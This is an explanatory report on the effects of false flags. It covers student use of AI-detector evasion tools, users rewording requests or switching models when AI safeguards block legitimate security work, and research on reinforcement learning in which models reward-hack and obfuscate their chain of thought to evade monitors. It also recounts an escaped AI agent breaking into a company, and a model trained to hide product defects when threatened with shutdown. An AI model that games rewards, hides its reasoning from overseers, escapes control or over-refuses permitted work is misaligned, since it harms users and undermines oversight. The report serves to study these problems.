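The two detectors flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Nobody knows how many of the scholars had used AI on their abstracts, so these figures can't be treated as false positive rates.

### What honest students do about it

Detectors are a familiar part of school life. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 43% of American public school teachers of grades six to twelve said they used them regularly. Chambers and Kelley cite another, from 2023, in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. Black teenagers reported this about twice as often as white and Latino ones. Professional writers now face similar accusations, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing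 was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*

Some students respond by using humanizers, which can cost around $20 a month. NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* draws on conversations with ten students and faculty members. Some humanizer users want to hide cheating, while others say they don't use AI in their work and only want to avoid a false accusation.

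*AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI* (Maye, 2026), an essay in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, describes a student who had heard that em dashes might set off detectors and began running her writing through AI tools to see how it would register. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* reports that she had always written her own work and that she adjusted her drafts based on the results. It also describes another student who was falsely accused in a different class, then subscribed to several AI services and studied detection methods to avoid a repeat. Both stories come from Maye, so they are one teacher's observations.

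Students may also strip out richer vocabulary or more confident phrasing, according to TechSpot. Simplifying one's own prose by hand makes the writing worse and fits the literal definition of evasion, but it doesn't deceive anyone about who wrote the essay. If a detector then labels the essay human, it is right. Putting an honest essay through a humanizer is different, because a machine has then rewritten it and a "human" verdict becomes less accurate.

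The simplest defense for honest writers is to keep drafts and a revision history. Karr and colleagues recommend that schools look at these, along with the student's explanation of the work, before acting on a flag. Keeping these records gives context rather than evading detection, but cheats can fake them. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes social-media ads for humanizers and for "autotypers", programs that enter finished text into a document as if someone were typing it.

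### How much evasion do false flags cause?

None of these studies measures what share of evasion is caused by false flags. The personal accounts are good evidence that false flags lead some people to evade filters, because these people explain their motives and sometimes describe being falsely flagged first. But a count of humanizer subscriptions or coded words would also include people who evade filters for other reasons.

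Some of those people are breaking the rules. The Oman Observer's advertisers openly offer to help students cheat. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes coded spelling that keeps content promoting eating disorders on social media when a filter would be right to remove it. Coded words also spread by imitation. Someone who has never had a video removed may write "seggs" because other people in their feed do.

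Writers also change their style because people may suspect them of using AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. In about a third of the cases where an officer thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero had not classified it that way. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. A student who stops using em dashes may be worried about a reader like this, and a perfect detector wouldn't remove that worry unless the reader trusted it.

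Students often fear being wrongly flagged even when they haven't been. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that students discussed detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% against 20.4%), and that many feared a future false positive rather than responding to an actual one. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a poll in which three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. A student support company commissioned the poll, and some of those students may have been using AI against the rules.

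*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes the closest thing to a causal test, an experiment in which researchers warned some writers that software would scan their submissions for AI. They expected the warned writers to edit more and try to sound human, but warned and unwarned writers were indistinguishable on every behavioral and style measure tested. This weakens the idea that merely mentioning detectors changes how people write. However, the experiment didn't test the effect of a false accusation, which is much harsher than a warning.

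Isley and colleagues' data allow a rough calculation for one setting. GPTZero flagged 56% of the program's 2025 applicants, although the program banned AI. At that rate, it would flag 560 of 1,000 applicants, and the other 440 or so may all be honest. If it still wrongly flags 0.8% of honest applicants, about four of the 560 flags are false. The program didn't screen essays with a detector, but suppose it had, and suppose that wrongly flagged applicants were ten times as likely to disguise their next essay as correctly flagged ones. They would still account for only about 7% of the evasion that followed a flag. In a class where just 5% of students used AI and the detector caught them all, wrongly flagged students would account for about 60% under the same assumptions.

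Neither figure includes people who evade out of fear alone. If 5% of the 440 unflagged applicants put essays they wrote themselves through a humanizer as a precaution, that would be 22 people, more than five times the number with a false flag. Rumors about detectors could then cause more evasion than the detectors' mistakes, and a more accurate detector would help only once students believed it was more accurate.

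## What do users do when AI safeguards block legitimate work?

People who use AI models for work often see at once that a safeguard has stopped them. They may be able to switch to another model within minutes, whereas a student who fears that a detector will misjudge an essay can't choose a different detector. The best-documented case comes from 2026, when Anthropic put unusually broad filters on the most capable model it had offered to the public.

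### The Fable 5 launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same underlying model, called Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of vetted organizations because it was so good at hacking. To offer the model to everyone else as Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

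How much a user loses when a request is flagged depends on how they reach the model. In the apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically and the user gets a notice. For programmers who build Claude into their own software, Anthropic's system card for the model says that a flagged request fails, with a category given as the reason, unless they have set up a fallback. L in the evasion inequality is therefore small for an app user, who loses only the difference between two good models, and possibly large for a programmer, who may lose the whole job.

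Published fallback rates differ. Anthropic reported in its launch post that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A figure of 0.05% of queries has also circulated, but it isn't in the launch post. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* likewise describes the affected share of queries as tiny. Both figures could be true, because a session can contain many queries. If each flagged session had one flagged query, a 5% session rate would match a 0.05% query rate if sessions averaged 100 queries. That average is plausible for long coding jobs but not for ordinary chats, so the session figure is safer to rely on.

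Anthropic also planned a separate safeguard that would quietly make the model less useful to people building frontier language models. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card's figure for this safeguard, 0.03% of traffic. After an immediate outcry, described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. Users can't respond to a flag they never see, but they may start to suspect every disappointing answer.

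The 5% figure includes correct flags. It is also an average, so a biologist could be flagged in nearly every session while a novelist goes all year without a flag.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

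### Harmless science questions

Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a model turns down harmless requests, usually ones that look dangerous. Fable 5's launch produced a rough equivalent by accident, because the classifiers kept interrupting ordinary tests of the model's ability. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, collects the results:

| Test | Share flagged |
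|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | about 40% (inferred) |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The GPQA figure follows from two scores that the testing company Vals AI published. The score was 93.18%, the second-best on record at Vals AI, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56%, which ranked 94th, when every refusal counted as wrong. The 37.6-point gap is the share of all test questions that the classifiers flagged and Opus 4.8 then got right. If Opus 4.8 got about 93% of the flagged questions right, the classifiers flagged roughly 40% of the test.

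These two scores also show how much the fallback matters. Someone working through GPQA in the app would have received good answers throughout and had little reason to disguise a question, but a program that treated refusals as failures would have lost two answers in five. The fallback worked less well on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

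All of these tests date from June. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1, released in September, still has biology and cybersecurity safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), but the June rates probably overstate how often a biology student runs into them today.

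### Which blocks are mistakes?

Security professionals have complained the most. Anthropic's four categories of cyber use help distinguish classifier errors from intentional blocks. Anthropic means to allow the benign category, which includes log analysis, incident response, reverse-engineering malware, and fixing known flaws. It deliberately blocks exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw) and penetration testing, because it classes both as high-risk dual use.

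One engineer's blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), complains about both a mistaken block and the policy itself. The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product they were working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. By the Fable 5 list, that block was an error. The engineer also objects that Claude won't help determine whether published attack code could be adapted to attack their own services. That work is close to exploit development, so this second objection is to the policy.

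Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, defends this kind of work because a suspected flaw is hard to confirm without trying to exploit it. The flaw may turn out to be unreachable in practice, or to depend on a rare configuration. TechCrunch interviewed Anley and other researchers in July 2026, and *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, summarizes what they said. Anley's argument is a good one for changing the rule or granting exceptions to it, but it isn't a complaint about accuracy.

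Searching for flaws falls between these two cases. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. It is less concerned about flaws that other tools can find, though it still blocks a large fraction of such requests. Someone who asks for a security review can't know in advance which kind of flaw the model will find, so the blocks can look arbitrary even when the classifier follows its instructions.

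A blocked user loses the same amount of time whether the block was mistaken or intended, and has the same motive to reword the request or leave. A more accurate classifier would reduce that motive only for people blocked by mistake.

### Hugging Face and the 17,000 events

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had AI agents analyze the log to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

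Hugging Face first tried to analyze an attack with frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Analyzing an attack this way means submitting pieces of it, including real commands and exploit code, and Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

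Hugging Face didn't name the providers, so the blocks can't be attributed to Anthropic. If the providers' rules were similar to Anthropic's, the blocks were errors, because Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign.

Even a low flag rate can disrupt jobs like this. Suppose an analyst splits 17,000 events into 170 batches, and each batch has an independent 1% chance of being blocked. The chance of losing at least one batch is 82%. With a 5% chance per batch, it is over 99.9%. The missing batch might contain the one step that explains the break-in, and such batches are more likely to be blocked because they hold the most attack code.

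Retellings of the case differ from Hugging Face's own account. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, refers to a single unnamed American model, while Hugging Face wrote of several. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, later wrote that the switch had delayed the response, a detail Hugging Face hadn't reported. Talos also identified the attacker as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped during a test. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model had attacked it when it published its account.

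This is the strongest single piece of evidence that blocking legitimate work drives users to leave, because the company gave its own account of what it did and why. But Hugging Face is unusual. Its business is hosting open-weight models, and Talos points out that most organizations lack the expertise to switch so quickly. Forlini notes that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has spoken out against restricting open-source AI models. The disclosure itself is more measured. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines, but added that this wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

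### Rewording the request

There is less evidence that professionals reword blocked requests. Antipov reports complaints that the same request can get a detailed answer, a trimmed one or a refusal on different days, even for users the companies have verified. Specialists then spend time searching for phrasing that works and proving that their work is legitimate.

Proving that the work is legitimate counts as adding context. Searching for phrasing could be either adding context or evasion, and Antipov gives no examples or numbers that would show which.

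Inconsistent safeguards could also teach people to reword requests when rewording doesn't help. If a borderline request has a 50% chance of getting through each time, however the user phrases it, half of those who reword it after a refusal will succeed on the next try. Many will credit the new wording, though resending the original would have worked just as often. TikTok creators developed conflicting theories about TikTok's filter in much the same way, and security researchers might pass on phrasing tips that have no effect.

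### Moving to another model

Switching to another model is better documented. Antipov says some teams turn to open-weight models on their own computers after a cloud service refuses them. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions are pushing law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open-weight models, including the GLM family that Hugging Face used. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stops as soon as it recognizes a security task, which makes it almost useless for finding bugs.

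Other researchers weren't much bothered because they use AI for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code or writing a helper tool, and look for the flaws themselves. A safeguard on vulnerability research rarely affects them, so they have little to gain from evading it or leaving.

Exit may not be more common than rewording, even though it is better documented. A company can announce a change of supplier without embarrassment, and may even get some publicity from it. Few people will tell a reporter that they disguised a request to get past a safeguard, particularly if they want to keep their account. For AI companies, rewording is easier to see than exit, because reworded requests appear in their logs, while someone who leaves just stops sending requests.

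Cisco Talos recommends that security teams audit how often models refuse their requests and switch automatically to another model after a refusal. It describes several ways to depend less on a provider's rules. One is a gateway that keeps most work on a frontier cloud model and forwards each refused request to a smaller, unrestricted model that the team controls. Anthropic's optional fallback for programmers works similarly, but sends the request to another Claude model.

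A gateway that reroutes only refused tasks could make sense for busy teams that get few refusals and would never consider leaving the cloud model altogether. Suppose a refusal delays a team by 30 minutes, and using its own weaker model adds two minutes per task. Moving all its work to that model saves time only if the cloud model refuses more than one task in 15, or about 6.7%. With a gateway, the team spends the extra two minutes only on refused tasks and saves 28 minutes on each, so it saves time overall at any refusal rate once it has made up for the time spent on setup. At a 1% refusal rate and 500 tasks a week, it would save 140 minutes a week, enough to make up for 40 hours of setup in about 17 weeks.

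Sending every request to the cloud first is safe only if refusals have no further consequences. Delangue told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an incident can't risk having their account flagged. If a provider suspends accounts after repeated refusals, a team may prefer to keep all its security work on its own machines.

### Reasons to leave that have nothing to do with flags

Many of the same people would have moved some of their work even if the safeguards had been perfectly accurate. Antipov notes that an undisclosed software flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or millions, and that a leak would let criminals use it before a fix exists. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, said that colleagues use frontier cloud models mainly for reverse engineering and prefer local systems for finding bugs and writing exploits, so that the material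 stays on infrastructure they control. Hugging Face also saw a benefit in keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems, though it had been willing to use commercial models first.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of that class, which gave privacy-minded users another reason to leave. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because it didn't want to hand over its private questions. A simple count of lost users would include the foundation, even though its absence had nothing to do with false positives.

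Price also affects whether users leave, but it doesn't always favor leaving. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), which adds up for agents that read logs all day. Running a large model privately can also be expensive. Cisco Talos warns of long waits for chips, high upfront costs and a need for specialist staff.

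Whether blocked users switch models depends partly on the quality of the alternatives. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, found Fable 5 considerably better than almost every other public model he had used, as Fortune (2026) reported, so users who left it altogether would lose a much stronger model. But users whose requests are flagged get Opus 4.8 instead. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, was on a par with Opus 4.8. If so, someone whose security requests keep falling back loses little by sending those requests to GLM-5.2. A fallback keeps such users only while the fallback model is better or more convenient than the models they can download.

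The timing makes it hard to separate these motives for researchers who switched models that summer. Within about three weeks, Fable 5 launched with broad classifiers, was unavailable for 19 days, and returned with a classifier that raised more false alarms. A strong free alternative appeared in the same period. Open-weight models were becoming more useful for security work anyway. Lawfare reports that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with them, even when the models are less capable than the newest frontier models.

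### Nobody has counted

All of this evidence comes from cases, interviews and advice, and none of it measures how often users evade safeguards or leave. Articles about safeguards hindering researchers also tend to feature the researchers affected. No published study appears to have followed a sample of users after a refusal to see how many gave up, explained themselves, appealed, reworded the request or left. Users of the Claude apps may most often do nothing, because another model has already answered.

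AI companies could do such a study with their own logs. Requests that score just above a classifier's threshold are nearly the same as those that score just below it, but only the former get flagged. If users whose requests were flagged were more likely than the others to send a disguised version next, or to stop using the service within a month, the flag would be the probable cause. Someone would still have to judge which rewordings were disguises and which were honest explanations.

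Anthropic's August update allows another test of how users respond to false flags, because biology fallbacks fell sharply while the cybersecurity rules stayed broadly the same. If false flags had been driving biologists away, biology requests should have increased afterward relative to security requests. If biologists had learned to disguise their questions, researchers could check the logs to see whether they went back to plain wording once it worked. Neither comparison could show whether users who left had moved to another model or given up on the task.

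## What does a model learn when its reasoning is penalised?

Users who reword a blocked request are trying to save time, but a model in training can end up doing something similar without any motive. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If attempts that leave out a certain phrase score better, the model uses that phrase less often, even if it has no information about the monitor.

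### One false flag, step by step

Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, takes several attempts at the same task and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward. It then makes every word in the above-average attempts more likely and every word in the below-average ones less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight honest, correct solutions to a programming problem, and each earns a reward of 1. In its reasoning for two of them, the model mentions that it could pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers, then rejects the idea. A monitor wrongly flags those two, and each loses 0.5. The average reward is now 0.875, so the six unflagged solutions are 0.125 above average and the two flagged ones are 0.375 below.

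All eight attempts contain much the same code, so the upward and downward pushes on the probability of that code cancel out (6 × 0.125 = 2 × 0.375). The sentence about hard-coding appears only in the flagged attempts, so its probability is only pushed down. Without the flags, all eight attempts would have had the same score and the update would have changed nothing. In this example, the model learns only from the monitor's mistakes, and it learns to leave the sentence out.

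If the two flagged attempts really had hard-coded the answers, the penalty would have made both the hard-coding and the sentence about it less likely. After a false flag, there is no misconduct to discourage, so the penalty can only change harmless behavior.

The same model writes the reasoning for every task, so if it stops mentioning hard-coding on honest problems, it may also stop mentioning hard-coding when it does hard-code the answers. The monitor would then miss the misconduct. This last step is an inference, since no published study appears to have penalized only benign reasoning and then checked whether real misconduct became harder to detect.

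The inference also holds only if the false flags follow a pattern. Random flags would affect all wordings equally, and their effects would average out over many groups. But real monitors tend to react to particular content. For example, a few words about exploits apparently got Loukides's news digest blocked.

### A monitor that errs at random

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) come closest to testing this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. Exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. In some runs, a real monitor penalized suspected hacks. In others, they used an artificial monitor, which they simulated by reversing a random share of the correct verdicts.

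Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. The real monitors' errors followed patterns that training could exploit. For example, when the monitor was a language model, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%.

False flags and missed hacks equally narrowed the gap between the average rewards for honest attempts and hacks, as Png's formula predicts. A correct solution earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so they averaged 1.55 points before flags. With a 90% accurate monitor, false flags reduced that by 0.3 to 1.25. Hacks averaged 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points, which was 0.3 more than if the monitor had caught them all.

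Reversing verdicts at random creates misses as well as false positives, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false positives. The model also wrote no chain of thought, so the experiment can't show what happens to reasoning. It does suggest that systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

### When the penalty conflicts with the task

In 2025, OpenAI showed that training a model against a chain-of-thought monitor can lead to obfuscation, where the misconduct continues but the reasoning no longer reveals it. In other experiments, the reasoning stayed readable under similar pressure. One explanation is that obfuscation depends on whether two parts of the reward conflict.

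One part of the reward scores the final output and so shapes the computation that produces it, while the other scores the written reasoning and shapes only the text. The two parts conflict if any text that describes the computation needed to produce the output would score poorly. This happens when a model earns points for cheating on tests and loses points for writing about cheating. A rule that all reasoning must be in capital letters creates no conflict, because the model can describe its cheating in capitals.

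Researchers tested this account on two tasks, hiding a backdoor in code and tracking a series of coin flips. They measured monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from the information available to it. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. In the coin task, a conflicting length penalty led to abbreviations that obscured what the reasoning was about. Tracking coin flips is harmless, so benign reasoning can become unreadable too. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may explain why weak pressure often has no visible effect.

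On this account, false positives would do the most harm on benign tasks that resemble misconduct, which are also the tasks a monitor is most likely to flag by mistake. In the example with eight solutions, the model didn't need the remark about hard-coding to write the code. It can drop the remark and still describe its work accurately, so the damage should be small. But if the task is to repair a faulty test file, the model has to edit the tests, and reasoning that says so looks like reward hacking. If the monitor flags that reasoning, the best-scoring attempts will be those that edit the tests without mentioning it, which is also what a model would do to cheat undetected.

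### Penalties on the answer also reach the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, found that reasoning can become obfuscated even when developers take the precaution of penalizing only the final answer and never showing the reasoning to the monitor used in training. The paper identified two ways this can happen.

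Training a model to write safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe as well, because the same model writes both. The researchers countered this generalization by having separate models write the reasoning and the answer.

The other mechanism arises because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. Safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to a safe-looking answer, so when the answer scores well, the update also reinforces the reasoning. The fix was to remove the part of the update that reinforces the reasoning.

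The researchers tested three tasks and averaged ten runs per condition. In one task, Qwen3-8B could reliably find the answer only by reading the script that checked it, and the penalty applied to outputs that mentioned the script. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. Using both fixes eliminated the effect and kept the reward high.

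In another task, a model factored the derivatives of polynomials and was penalised when its answer wrote out the full derivative. The full derivative then disappeared from its reasoning as well. This is close to a false positive, since writing out a derivative is harmless. However, the problems can also be solved with the product rule, which doesn't require the full derivative, so the model may have partly changed its method instead of hiding the original one. The two fixes restored most of the missing text without reducing the reward.

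They worked less well on the third task, questions with hints. Used together, they kept the reasoning about as readable as it was without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero.

Obfuscation can also spread to tasks that weren't part of the training. In another experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with leaked clues. They told the models to ignore the clues, but rewarded them for using the clues and penalised them for revealing that they had. They trained each model on three sets of questions, then tested it on a fourth and on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief.

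The models also used the clues on the new questions, and the monitor flagged almost none of this when the penalty had applied to their reasoning. Obfuscation also spread when the penalty had applied only to a summary written after the reasoning. This supports the idea that wording learned on one task can carry over to others. However, the published graphs show the clearest of four runs, and the effect was weaker when the clues appeared in ordinary prose instead of a labeled block. The training also rewarded real misconduct throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether habits learned from false flags would spread the same way.

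### Obfuscation without a monitor

Reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalizes suspicious text. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with flawed scoring. The scorer for a math task accepted any negative number as correct. The scorer for translating theorems into the formal language Lean checked only syntax, so a statement with no real content could pass.

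In both of these tasks, the models began to write reasoning that looked genuine and then gave answers that exploited the flaw. This happened without a monitor's penalty in the reward, and adding one made it worse. In the third task, programming, hacking declined for about the first 400 training steps under the penalty but then returned, with reasoning that hid it from the monitor. The researchers had encouraged hacking in the math and programming tasks with hints or examples, so the results don't show how often this would happen unprompted.

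Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, isolated one cause by training pairs of models with identical instructions. One model in each pair earned rewards for following the instructions, and the other for something else. For example, both might be told to stay within a word limit, but the second earned a reward only for exceeding it. Across three tasks and three base models, the wrongly rewarded models hacked in 87% of their outputs and the others in 5%. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. The reasoning was mostly about the instructions, and in some programming runs it shrank to phrases like "Output code".

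These findings make the effect of false positives harder to test. If monitorability declines after a developer adds an over-sensitive monitor to training, it might have declined without the monitor too. To check, the developer would need a second training run without the monitor, and ideally a third with a monitor that raises fewer false alarms.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to track monitorability during two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and didn't decline materially afterward. Two runs are a small sample, but they suggest that experiments built around a known loophole may overstate the risk of a decline in ordinary training.

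### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers can also train a model to write more informative reasoning. In their information-theory paper, Anwar and colleagues did this by rewarding mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For an output o, a prompt x and reasoning z, they estimated it by comparing the output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability across the reasoning from all attempts at the same prompt:

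log p(o | x, z) − log [average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all attempts k]

Suppose a program has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning from its own attempt, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of all four is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98 using natural logarithms. If the reasoning in every attempt were only "Output code", the program would be equally probable after each one and the score would be zero. The researchers also divided by the output's length so that long outputs wouldn't have an advantage.

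They proved that reasoning can't help even an ideal monitor unless it carries some information about the output. But that isn't sufficient, because the information might be about something irrelevant, such as variable names. In practice, the reward worked fairly well even alongside a monitor's penalty. Hacking disappeared over time in the programming task, never emerged in the math task, and declined in the Lean task.

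A follow-up by the same group, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to repair a model that already hid its hacking. They rewarded mutual information again, this time concentrating on the least informative reasoning. They also limited how much the output that follows from a given piece of reasoning could change, which discourages the model from developing a private code. The results below are for programming, with precision calculated from the other columns:

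| Model | Attempts that were hacks | Hacks flagged (recall) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 75% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 78% |
| Without the limit on changes | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 25% |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 70% |

The full method made the remaining hacks much easier to catch and barely increased false alarms. Without the limit, the monitor caught more than half the hacks, but three out of four of its flags were false, partly because hacks had become rarer. Rewarding longer reasoning alone hardly helped.

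Hacking declined mostly because the model wrote different reasoning that led to correct code, rather than because it admitted to hacks. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

The method also worked on a customer-support model that had learned concealment from fine-tuning documents, without any penalty on its reasoning. The model was trained to hide product defects, then on descriptions of a monitor and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected such reasoning. Its reasoning became less revealing. Retraining reduced the share of responses that denied a defect from 55.6% to 24.5%, and raised the share of those denials that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%.

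Yan and Hewitt instead used a language model to work out what the reward actually favored, then trained the monitored model to state this in its reasoning. The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%, but false alarms also rose, including on models trained on the correct reward. False alarms rose most in a task where the model compared two responses that people liked equally. The correct reward for this task favored scores as close to a tie as possible, whatever the quality of the responses. When a correctly trained model stated that goal in its reasoning, the monitor often flagged it.

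One of the paper's measures, recall multiplied by the share of correctly trained outputs that the monitor does not flag, rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Dividing by recall suggests the false positive rate rose from about 6% to about 30%, though this is very rough because it divides averages across several models and tasks. More candid reasoning can therefore produce more false positives. A developer who then penalized the flagged reasoning would train the model to lose the candor they had just added.

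### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let graders see reasoning that they did not intend to affect the reward. A grader, often another language model, reads a model's attempt at a task and helps set the reward for it. A grader that can see the reasoning may give the attempt a lower score if the reasoning looks bad, even if nobody instructed it to look for misconduct.

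Anthropic disclosed its most recent case in the *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026). According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen reasoning from Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

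Redwood, an AI safety research group, thinks that checking 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of examples are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. At 0.01%, the chance is about 1%, so small leaks need automated checks. One such check is to change only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes.

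The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made it as well. Graders had seen the reasoning in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and other models were also affected. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that model's monitorability score.

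In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is that weak pressure could add up over a very large training run without affecting the monitorability score. OpenAI had shown Redwood an early draft of its report and added information that Redwood asked for.

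In a hypothetical example from Redwood, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stays the same, so a general monitorability score wouldn't change. Exposed attempts were 1.5% of the total, so this would affect 15 in a million of all attempts. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses it might have, the affected attempts would contain 150 million tokens.

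That is still a lot of training compared with published experiments. Each of Wong and colleagues' programming runs used 102,400 attempts, or about 50 million tokens if an attempt averages 500. The model learned to evade monitors in many of those runs, but the penalties were deliberate and strong.

OpenAI also tested how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties but thinks rare admissions of bad goals might disappear sooner. It puts the chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind at about 3%. Even then, it expects the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do harm. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

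Redwood also considers it very plausible that the accidental grading matters less than other influences, including training on text from earlier models whose reasoning was already misleading and spillover from penalties on outputs.

Most training attempts presumably involve no misconduct, so if the graders did mark down suspicious-looking reasoning, much of it was probably harmless. The accidents may have put some pressure on harmless reasoning, but the published findings don't separate this from pressure on reasoning that involves misconduct. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments, focusing on rare admissions of bad goals. A version that penalized only harmless reasoning could measure the effect of false positives directly.

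## Do false alarms or misses push a model in training to hide?

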